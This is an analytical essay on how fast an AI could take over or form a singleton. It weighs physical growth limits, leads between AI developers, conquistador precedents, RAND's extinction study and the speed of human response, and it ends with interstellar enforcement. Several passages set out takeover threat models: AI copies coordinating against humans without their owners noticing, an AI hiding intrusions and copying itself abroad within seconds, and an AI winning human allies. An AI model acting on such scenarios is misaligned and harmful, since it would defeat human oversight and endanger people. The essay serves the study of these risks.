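Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the heat that humanity gives off at about 23 TW and the sunlight that warms the Earth at about 120,000 TW. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) gives 1,360 W per square metre for sunlight at the top of the atmosphere and 29% for the share the planet reflects. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so these figures leave an average of 240 W per square metre of surface, which also comes to about 120,000 TW in total.

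Six doublings from 20 TW reach 1,280 TW, about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would take six years at one doubling a year, or twelve weeks at one a fortnight. This much power amounts to 2.5 W per square metre, roughly two-thirds of the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

Abbot and Malani cite climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse effect, which would make the Earth uninhabitable. Waste heat starting at 20 TW would match that extra sunlight after nine or ten doublings. This would take about 300 years at the 2.3% annual growth in energy use that earlier writers assumed, but less than five months if it doubled every two weeks.

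The heat calculation applies in full to nuclear power and fossil fuels. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, though dark panels absorb more of it than pale desert does. Their limit is land area. Binder calculates that his film would produce about 6,000 TW if it covered all the world's land, and an economy that already used 20 TW would reach that after about eight doublings. Moving industry off the planet would avoid both limits, but on Earth such an economy could keep doubling every fortnight for only a few months.

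### Would chips run short first?

According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production probably has the longest delay of the processes by which AI could speed up its own progress. If demand for chips doubled every year, a factory that took three years to build would need enough capacity to meet eight times the demand that existed when construction began.

Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back for long. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, and he argues that companies could make up for long lead times by building more capacity at once. But his tables average over whole industries, and he accepts that they might not show a shortage in one small part of an industry.

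How soon chips ran short would depend on how much computing each robot needed. If controlling a robot took 10^15 operations per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range for the human brain, the AI chips running at the end of 2026 could control nearly 80 million robots. That would be enough for the first four or five years of Binder's expansion if the chips did nothing else. If each robot needed 10^17 operations per second, the same chips could control fewer than 800,000, and chips would limit growth almost from the start.

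### Jobs that machines can't do

A few tasks that only people can perform might also limit industry's growth. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could leave the other 19 tasks and move to the remaining one. That works if the remaining task is easy to learn, such as guarding a gate, but it would take years to train office workers as the engineers who polish mirrors for chip-making machines.

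Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around such weak links. They assume that tasks complement each other, so even unlimited output of most tasks can't make up for a shortage of one. Suppose there are 20 equally important tasks, and machines do 19 of them ten times as fast while the last one stays at its old speed. With moderately strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), total output rises only about sevenfold.

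Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Their record of past automation is weak evidence, since they built it by asking a chatbot which tasks machines had taken over and when. They also warn that the numbers may change.

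Jones and Tonetti's results conflict with Binder's less than they seem to. In their model too, the explosion comes when machines take over the last tasks, and Binder measures time from that moment. Cunningham (2026) makes much the same point in *Taking AGI Literally*, arguing that if a bottleneck remains because machines can't do some human task, full automation hasn't arrived yet. Jones and Tonetti dispute how quickly full automation will arrive.

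### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the whole process will be slow. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as expecting the large economic effects "on the timescale of decades".

They see limits on speed at every stage, from inventing a method to turning it into products and getting people to use them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pointed out that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He compared its spread with the electrification of factories, which required companies to reorganise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational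 change limits the pace more than progress in AI does.

Cunningham calculates how slow adoption would affect growth if the economy's potential output doubled every year but actual output closed only 3.5% of the gap each year. At that rate, half of a fixed gap would remain after 20 years. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level, and actual output would have roughly tripled. After ten years, actual output would be 70 times its starting level. That is only 7% of potential output, which puts it about four years behind, but actual output would nearly double every year from about the sixth year on.

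The calculation assumes that potential output keeps doubling no matter how little of it people use. That may be reasonable for software, which companies can copy, but it is less reasonable for factories, because machines can't build more machines until someone installs them. If slow adoption also held back the construction of robots and power stations, it would lower the growth rate itself, and the delay would keep getting longer.

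A better reply is that existing companies wouldn't have to reorganise or adopt anything, because a new automated sector could start at 0.1% of the economy and grow by building its own factories. It would still need land, permits, grid connections and suppliers, so governments and utilities could slow it down. An AI that already directed a government, as in Claim 2, could remove many of those obstacles.

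In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the comparison with earlier technologies correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. But he doubts that any single laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Governments could also forbid the robots. Binder and Cunningham both answer that the profits would be too tempting. Binder argues that if one country refused, another would eventually allow the factories. That may be true, but that country would still need advanced chips and the machines that make them. A few governments can restrict those, at least until the country could make its own.

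### Possible growth and likely growth

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, and Binder largely agrees. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

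But some experts expect modest growth even if AI advances quickly. Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts thought this would add only about 1.5% to growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. They could defend that figure by arguing that the remaining tasks would be weak links that limit growth. Otherwise they would have to say which obstacle to growth Binder underestimates, because industry still doubles every three years in his slowest case, which accounts for consumption, poorer ore and construction delays.

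## Compare its speed with that of rivals and defenders

An AI's industry could double every few months without giving it power over anyone whose industry grew just as fast. The speed of light, energy supplies and factory schedules limit its rivals too, so anyone proposing a takeover scenario has to show that the AI would be faster than everyone able to stop it.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two powers start from the same size and grow in the same way, but one starts *L* years later. If their stock of robots doubles every *T* years, the leader always has more by this factor:

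**advantage = 2^(L/T)**

Outproducing one follower is easier than outproducing everyone else combined. If the rest of the world starts growing *L* years after the leader, the leader can outproduce it only if the leader's initial share of world output was above 1/(1 + 2^(L/T)).

| Lead | Doubling time | Advantage over an equal | Starting share needed to outproduce everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
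| 3 months | 1 month | 8 times | 11% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 1.19 times | 46% |
| 3 months | 4 years | 1.04 times | 49% |
| 2 years | 1 month | 17 million times | almost nothing |
| 2 years | 1 year | 4 times | 20% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 1.4 times | 41% |

The figure of 17 million is doubtful because it takes 24 doublings, and the world's power supply could double only about nine times before it reached the limits of sunlight and heat. A leader that reached these limits would stop growing, and the follower would catch up unless the leader used its advantage first.

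The formula also compares quantities, and a larger quantity doesn't guarantee victory. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast, suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure probably comes from how long economies have taken to double in the past. But a country with twice the population can have twice the output with the same technology. The American economy was roughly twice the size of the Soviet one for much of the Cold War, and nuclear weapons still made an attack far too dangerous for either side.

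### How close the leaders are

Leads in AI have been short. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of it for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

By late 2026 several developers were almost level. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model did Epoch's own office tasks to the standard Epoch expects of employees. Results on a second index are similar. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence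 Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 is first, but Astra scores higher, by 79 to 75, on a trial test of planning and acting in the physical world.

The gap between countries is wider than the gap between companies. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, finds that the distance between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". Both can be right, because a model several months behind may score nearly as well on a test that the leading models have almost mastered. Epoch AI also calculates that models whose parameters anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

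The world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. At that pace, capacity grows 1.5-fold over a three-month lead and 2.4-fold over a seven-month lead. A leading developer uses at most a tenth of the world's AI chips, so with a three-month lead it could overtake everyone else combined only if its capacity doubled more than once a month. New chips can't arrive that fast, so nearly all the growth would have to come from better software.

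These indexes rank only models that outsiders can test. A developer that kept its best model private could have a longer lead than public rankings show.

### Why slow building helps the followers

Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow everyone else, and physical limits strengthen his case. If the leader needs a year to double its industry, others have that year to copy it, trade with it, ally against it or interrupt it.

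Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which asks whether a country could come to dominate through economic growth alone, gives the best account of how rivals copy technology. When OpenAI announced o1, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

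However, a rival that copies knowledge still needs the factories to use it. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans. A rival that stole a leading model could send all trillion parameters abroad in 80 seconds over a fast link, but it would then have to run the model on whatever chips it already owned.

Trade would spread robots beyond the leading country. Forethought imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories to make new kinds of robots. Most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and they would build the next generation there. The leader could refuse to trade, but no country makes everything it needs. In Forethought's illustration of a sudden end to trade, output temporarily falls to a third of its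 previous level everywhere.

The followers could also combine. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an alliance of all other countries would start with about three times as much.

Interruption takes the fewest resources of the four, because a rival can blockade or bomb a factory without building an equal one. Forethought's analysis leaves out military intervention, which makes outgrowing the world look easier than it would be. A chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide. But an attack on a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so a leader with nuclear weapons might be able to build openly.

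### How a small lead could grow

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and with many competitors. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

He borrows the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had that kind of advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage as 30 years did then.

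The warships show a problem with Kokotajlo's scaling, because a navy that knew how to build an ironclad still had to wait for the shipyard. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold but a factory still takes six months to build, a four-month lead in design can run out before the first new weapon is finished. The scaling works better for software, such as programs that steer drones a country already has.

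Kokotajlo himself later found a different mistake, which he corrects in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, though the distance between them grows. Two projects behave the same way if each uses only its own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only slightly, but both move much faster, so the lead in time becomes much shorter.

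Suppose a project's secret ideas are worth one year of the world's progress. If progress becomes ten times faster and the stock of secrets stays the same, everyone else will catch up in about five weeks. In the formula, *L* shrinks along with *T*, so the advantage doesn't change. To gain from faster progress, the leader has to produce a large part of it and keep that part secret.

Kokotajlo said this overturned his main argument. He still thinks a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thinks a small organisation could win by taking control of a large one, as when a company captures its own government. That route doesn't depend on outproducing anyone.

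The case from compounding growth is stronger for countries. Forethought argues that once machines can do all the work, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones, because more output buys more machine labour. In its simple model, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* grows as:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

If two economies have sizes 1 and 0.5 and *k* is 0.1 per year, the larger starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. The larger is three times as big after five years and 11 times as big after nine. The equation gives infinite output at ten years, so it can describe growth for only part of that period.

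If countries trade freely, the trading bloc grows as a unit, so the leader needs more than half of world output to win on its own. Forethought considers this possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Forethought finds the spread of technology to followers the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest. It concludes that a leader probably could, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying. It doubts that American companies would go along with this, because they would be competing to sell the technology. An alliance that restricted exports to authoritarian states might manage it, and so might a small group that had seized power with AI's help.

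A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, then has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To pass that, the company's capital would have to double every month, growing 512-fold. If it doubled in one year, which is Forethought's own estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would grow by only 68% in nine months. With Binder's doubling time of four to eight months, it would grow two- to fivefold. According to a later note on the page, success is more plausible if the AI has first gone through a period of rapid self-improvement, but the company would still have to turn better designs into machines within nine months.

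A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks almost to stop once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing. In the commenter's view, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about leaks is plausible. Avoiding an attack or embargo would be harder than getting the head start, since a small nation would have to import machinery for an industrial explosion, which would give its neighbours a long time to decide how to respond.

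### Winning with what already exists

Holden Karnofsky avoids most of these difficulties. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that AI systems no cleverer than skilled people could defeat humanity through numbers, money, human allies and existing equipment. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of able humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers would have no bodies on Earth.

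Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His estimate was for about 2036. In late 2026, running that many copies at 120 W each would take roughly all the AI chips in the world. A single developer's share, a tenth of those chips, would support about 28 million copies, more than ten times the number of people in the American armed forces and their reserves.

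He also answers the objection that rival AIs would keep each other in check. They would do so only if they stayed loyal to their owners or hostile to each other. If they sided with one another against people, having many developers would offer no protection. The close race between developers doesn't refute this serious point.

But the scenario would then be about a coalition of AIs from competing companies, which would become a singleton only if its members agreed on a common authority or one of them subdued the others. The AIs would also have to find out, without their owners noticing, whether the others were willing to join. In Anthropic's experiment, even copies of a single model took each other for saboteurs. Karnofsky assumes cooperation because he wants to show what would happen if AIs cooperated.

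### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

History offers a test of whether a small force can win by using other people's strength. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* compares three conquests of the early 16th century:

| Conqueror | His own soldiers | Time taken | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 2 years | 80,000–200,000 native allies, smallpox |
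| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 at first | 40 years to complete control | Inca civil war, an epidemic, some Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports | Usually about 1,000 | 7 years | Local allies, better ships |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can conquer large parts of the world with somewhat better technology and diplomacy, even if it knows little about its opponents at first and its members constantly quarrel. An AI might therefore not need an overwhelming advantage. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror wins a small fight and gains allies, who help to win a bigger one.

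Historians give the allies a much larger part. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall (2023) rejects the idea that a few Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. He shows that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without its native enemies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who supplied food, a safe refuge and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

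This weakens the claim that 500 men defeated an empire, but it supports the claim that matters for AI, that a small force can end up ruling after others do most of the fighting. Carballo also explains why the allies misjudged the bargain. Empires in the region usually taxed defeated cities and let them keep their own rulers, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect direct Spanish rule. People who accepted an AI's help against their rivals could make a similar mistake, although they would have had many more warnings.

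The role of disease is a more serious objection. A reader replied to Kokotajlo that smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and set off the civil war before Pizarro arrived, and had wrecked the Aztec chain of command before the final assault. Africans had immunity to the same diseases, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late 19th century. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall also lists disease among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with political rivalries and Spanish steel. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

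His best evidence against the objection is Albuquerque. *Conquerors* (2016), a review of Roger Crowley's book on the Portuguese, notes that Albuquerque gained tight control of Asian sea trade without help from disease. But he sought ports rather than empires, and the great powers inland remained independent. His success resembles control of a few essential networks more than control of the world.

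All three conquerors also had a safe base. The Aztecs, for example, could not sail to Seville. An AI's data centres are less safe because its opponents can drive to them. The fastest conquest took two years, which fits Claim 2 but not Claim 1.

### Yudkowsky's shortcut

Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that an AI would have to grow through human industry or politics. He expects a small improvement in design to produce a large jump in ability, just as a modest genetic difference produced a large gap between chimpanzees and humans. He also expects world economic output to show little sign of the jump beforehand, because regulators and slow-moving institutions would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much.

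His scenario corresponds to a very small *T* in the formula. If an AI's physical power doubled every day, a one-month lead would give it a billionfold advantage, and a ten-day lead a thousandfold advantage. Evidence that companies are three months apart would then not be reassuring, because even the second-placed company would be far too late.

A doubling time of a day requires a technology that nobody has. Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular machinery that copies itself from common materials. Bacteria can double in under an hour, so physics allows rapid self-copying. But bacteria took billions of years of trial and error to evolve, they stop multiplying when their food runs out, and they don't carry out plans. An AI would have to design something comparable mostly by thought, get it right after very few experiments, and have someone make the first batch without anyone realising what it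 was.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent mind could take over suddenly, and factory schedules can't prove him wrong. But his argument from chimpanzees is about ability and doesn't cover how long experiments take. Humans had roughly their present brains for well over 100,000 years before they built a power station. Much of that time went into accumulating knowledge, which an AI would inherit, but some went into testing and building, which it would still have to do. Anyone who accepts the sudden takeover must therefore assume an invention that takes little time to test and build, as well as superintelligence.

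### RAND's extinction study

Vermeer's team at RAND studied whether AI could cause the most extreme outcome, human extinction, and set aside whether it would want to. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining three dangers: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

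They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction in the other two scenarios. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need extinction as its goal, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to carry on without people, and enough skill at persuasion to get human help and keep its actions hidden until it had finished.

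Extinction requires much more than control. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and RAND would not count it as extinction. None of the three claims requires anyone to die, so the difficulty of extinction is poor evidence that takeover is difficult. RAND's list still helps judge speed, because a plan that needs human helpers and prolonged secrecy gives people many chances to discover it.

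### Time to notice, decide and act

People can stop an AI if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the AI needs to become unstoppable**

| Step | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Median of 11 days to discover an intruder in a computer network (Mandiant, 2024) | Seconds, if it has access to the data |
| Decide | 6 days for Kennedy to choose and announce a blockade of Cuba | 265 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to begin its answer at its highest setting |
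| Act through software | 78 minutes for CrowdStrike to withdraw its update | 80 seconds to send a copy to another continent |
| Act through new factories | 6 months or more | 6 months or more |

The first two human figures add up to 17 days. That is far too slow against an AI that needs only to copy itself and send instructions, but it leaves more than five months to spare against one that needs a new factory. The 11 days for noticing come from ordinary intrusions, and an AI that was good at hiding could stay unnoticed for much longer, which would also delay any decision.

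Shortening the middle step adds risk. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the 20th century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

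MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology can speed up without people speeding up too. For decision-makers, a tenfold acceleration is like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could gather facts and draft options much faster than a human staff, but a president would still have to read them, and a parliament would still have to follow its timetable.

Governments and companies can also decide in advance how to respond. A data centre's owner could tell its staff to cut the power whenever certain alarms went off, just as grid operators let relays trip a circuit without human approval. Defensive AI could watch for intruders at the same speed as the attacker. But these measures can produce false alarms, and if one shut down a hospital's computers every month, the hospital would soon disconnect the alarm system. Rules set in advance also cover only dangers that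 somebody has foreseen.

An AI is slowed down whenever it needs people to approve or carry out its plans. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after trials on thousands of people. A faster designer could have saved at most two days. An AI that governs through ministers has to wait for them to read its advice, and then for soldiers and builders to carry out the policy at human speed.

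### Which limits delay whom

| Limit | The AI | Its rivals | People defending themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A fraction of a second | The same, or less if they are closer to the target | Too short to matter |
| Chips and electricity | Must rent, capture or hide in what exists | Already own or rent most of it | Can switch it off, but depend on its services |
| New factories | Months to years | The same, plus the time they are behind | The same, but they can blockade or bomb the AI's |
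| Physical work | Few robots, so mostly people | The same | Billions of people, with armies and police |
| Human deliberation | Only where it needs consent | Where owners supervise their systems | Days or weeks for each large decision |

Human deliberation is the only limit that slows the defenders more than the AI, and it matters most in the first hours and days. After that, the need to build things begins to dominate, which favours whoever already has factories, power stations and armies. In 2026 those belong to many governments and companies that don't trust one another. Their rivalry makes it hard for an AI to capture them all at once, but it also makes it hard for them to agree on a response, and one of them might listen to an AI that offered it victory over the others.

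## Extend the judgement to other planets and stars

Signal delay barely restricts an AI that governs only the Earth, but it becomes the main limit for one that governs other stars. Messages between stars take years to arrive, and the forces that could enforce them take far longer.

### What a centre on Earth can still direct

The feedback limit for runaway processes also applies in space. A centre that reacts to reports can control such a process only if the doubling time is longer than about 0.69 times the round-trip latency.

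| Place | Round trip | Shortest doubling time the centre can control | What it can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds | Almost everything, including slow vehicles |
| Mars | 6–45 minutes | 4–31 minutes | Daily plans, budgets, appointments |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 5.9 years | Laws, designs, very slow projects |
| Across the galaxy | 200,000 years | 140,000 years | Little beyond rules set before departure |

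Soviet crews on Earth drove two rovers on the Moon in the early 1970s. Signals from Mars take so long to arrive that a rover there could roll off a cliff before anyone on Earth saw the edge, so NASA's rovers do much of their own steering and follow plans that engineers send about once a day. An AI on Earth could govern a Martian city much as a national government runs a distant province, as long as local systems dealt with fires and air leaks.

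Enforcing an order on another planet takes much longer than sending it. With present rockets, the trip to Mars takes six to nine months, and launch opportunities come only once every 26 months. If a colony rebelled just after one had passed, forces from Earth might need nearly three years to get there. In that time, the colony's industry would grow about sevenfold if it doubled every year. But Earth could also stop sending chips and spare parts, and a colony that couldn't make its own would eventually have to give in.

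That threat wouldn't work on a colony at another star, because spare parts would take decades to arrive and the colony would have to make everything itself. If its industry doubled every year, it would grow about 360-fold between sending a report to Earth and receiving the answer. The centre could order it to double only once every ten years, which would satisfy the feedback limit, but someone at the colony would have to enforce that order.

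### When a colony ends a singleton

In his note on singletons, Bostrom says that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. He also says that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

Signals and ships can cross our galaxy, so distance alone won't put colonies in it out of reach. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate clusters of galaxies for good, but *Our Future*, a collection of Robin Hanson's blog posts, puts that roughly a hundred billion years away. Until then, a singleton that spreads to the stars has to keep every colony from becoming independent. An AI could meet all three test claims on Earth and still not be a singleton if a self-sufficient colony on Mars could safely ignore it.

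Colonies might stay united without a ruler if they all wanted the same thing. Bostrom allows for this, because he counts common values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. A shared goal helps with the first of Bostrom's two powers, preventing threats, because it makes threats less likely. But it provides no way to stop a colony that changes its mind. It also provides little of the second power, effective control, because colonies that agree about the goal can still disagree about who should get which star.

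### Keeping a goal unchanged

The best-known case that a goal could last is *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argued that advanced AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, and that error correction and copies in many places could then preserve them. An institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings would interrupt it.

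Error correction works by storing each bit several times. The computer compares the copies, say once a day, and resets any that disagree with the majority. An error becomes permanent only if most copies of a bit flip on the same day. The table is for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, assuming each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping per day.

| Copies of each bit | Permanent errors in the whole model |
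|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 a day |
| 3 | One every 114 years |
| 5 | One every 34 billion years |

Five copies would be enough to last longer than the universe has existed so far, provided the faults were independent and someone kept replacing the hardware. They would not protect against a software bug that changed all five at once.

The calculation shows that a file can last, but an AI that keeps learning does not stay fixed like a file. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the argument is simplest if an AI's goals are separate from the rest of its mind, and nobody knows whether they would be. A colony could reduce the risk of drift by storing the founding version of its AI, restarting it every century and asking it to judge what its successors were doing. The successors would have to allow this and accept its verdict.

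Colonies can come into conflict even if their goals are perfectly preserved, because a goal may refer to whoever holds it. Two copies of the AI that both want to protect "this colony" want different things once they live in different colonies. Copies on Earth already disagree when they have different information, and copies light years apart couldn't settle a disagreement before acting. To stay united, they would need a goal that meant the same thing everywhere and rules for dividing up whatever they all wanted.

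### Selection for the fastest settlers

Evolution could pull colonies apart even if each one copied its goals carefully. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of settlers would be at the front of a wave of colonisation once it had been spreading for a long time. He assumed that their values varied or could change, that each colony chose its own strategy, and that nobody enforced property rights in empty star systems. The front would then belong to whichever settlers could keep up the highest average speed:

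**average speed = length of each hop / (time spent at each stop + flight time)**

Suppose two groups fly at half the speed of light between stars ten light years apart, so each flight takes 20 years. One group spends 20 years at each star before sending out new ships, and the other spends 200 years building a pleasant society first. After 10,000 years, the hasty group has spread 2,500 light years and the patient one about 450. In a flat disc like our galaxy, the hasty group could claim about 30 times as much area.

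In "Burning the Cosmic Commons", Hanson found that losses in flight would cancel out growth at the very front of colonization, so on average only one of the ships each star sent out would survive to found a new colony. The commons are the resources that settlers would burn up in this race.

If Hanson's assumptions hold, the centre loses control over territory first, because whoever reaches a star first takes it. The centre may later lose the power to prevent threats, once independent colonies have become numerous and rich.

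However, fast settlers could still have long-term goals. A group that wanted to build pleasant societies could race as hard as everyone else and start building only when no empty stars were left to claim. If carrying the extra instructions slowed its ships by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Obeying a distant government would cause a much longer delay. A colony 1,000 light years away that asked Earth for permission before each launch would wait 2,000 years for an answer, and its rivals would take the stars in the meantime. Selection for speed could therefore remove every colony that waited for orders without changing a final goal that the colonies shared.

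Selection also needs many generations. With hops of ten light years, a wave would take 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's model with one in which settlers travel much further at a time. Such long hops leave few generations for competition to act on, so they might lead to different strategies.

Much of the apparent conflict between Hanson and the lock-in argument comes from their different assumptions. Hanson assumes varied or changeable values and independent colonies, while Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could prevent both. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". If one AI controlled every launch from the solar system, it could ensure that everyone in the first wave had the same values and could not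 change them.

### Punishing a colony that breaks away

On Earth, a government can punish a rebellious province. Across light years, the news of the rebellion has to travel in one direction before a fleet can travel in the other:

**time until punishment arrives = distance / speed of light + distance / speed of fleet**

A fleet sent to punish rebels at the nearest star would arrive 47 years after the rebellion began if it moved at 10% of the speed of light. In *Our Future*, Hanson suspects that moving large forces faster than about 2% of the speed of light may require enormous resources. At that speed, the fleet would arrive after 217 years. Rebels whose industry doubled every year would have reached the limits of their star's resources long before either fleet arrived.

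An invading fleet also has to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that machinery at home can launch the ships, but they must carry their own fuel for braking. If their exhaust leaves at 5% of the speed of light, a ship arriving at 10% of the speed of light must weigh 7.4 tonnes before braking for every tonne it delivers, and a ship arriving at 20% must weigh 55 tonnes. Missiles don't need to brake, so destroying a colony is easier than occupying it.

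Lasers are faster still and give their targets no warning, but 80,000 Hours points out that nobody can redirect a beam after firing it. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict the positions of stars over that time, but not the position of a moving habitat.

A ruler on Earth could probably threaten the planets of a rebellious colony at the nearest star, since their orbits are predictable. But Earth's orbit is just as predictable. Once the colony had comparable weapons, the ruler could no longer prevent threats to its own existence, even if it could destroy the colony in return. It would have a deterrent, as nuclear powers do today, but it would not be a singleton.

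Other colonies might not help one that was attacked. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) asks who would punish an aggressor when every neighbour would prefer to strengthen its own defences. Nautilus compares a cosmic government to police who turn up three weeks after a robbery. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* criticises this view and calls its picture of lawless conflict in space "largely flawed". That could well be right, because colonies that are hard to invade may live peacefully side by side, but if they remained independent, nobody would rule them all.

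### An enforcer on every ship

Because punishment would come too late, Forethought proposes preventing violations locally. Every ship leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Robert Nozick's minimal state. It would keep a decisive strategic advantage within the new colony, watch large factories and computers, and stop any ship from leaving without a nightwatchman. It would enforce a short list of rules, such as respect for property and a ban on weapons that could destroy the galaxy, and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves.

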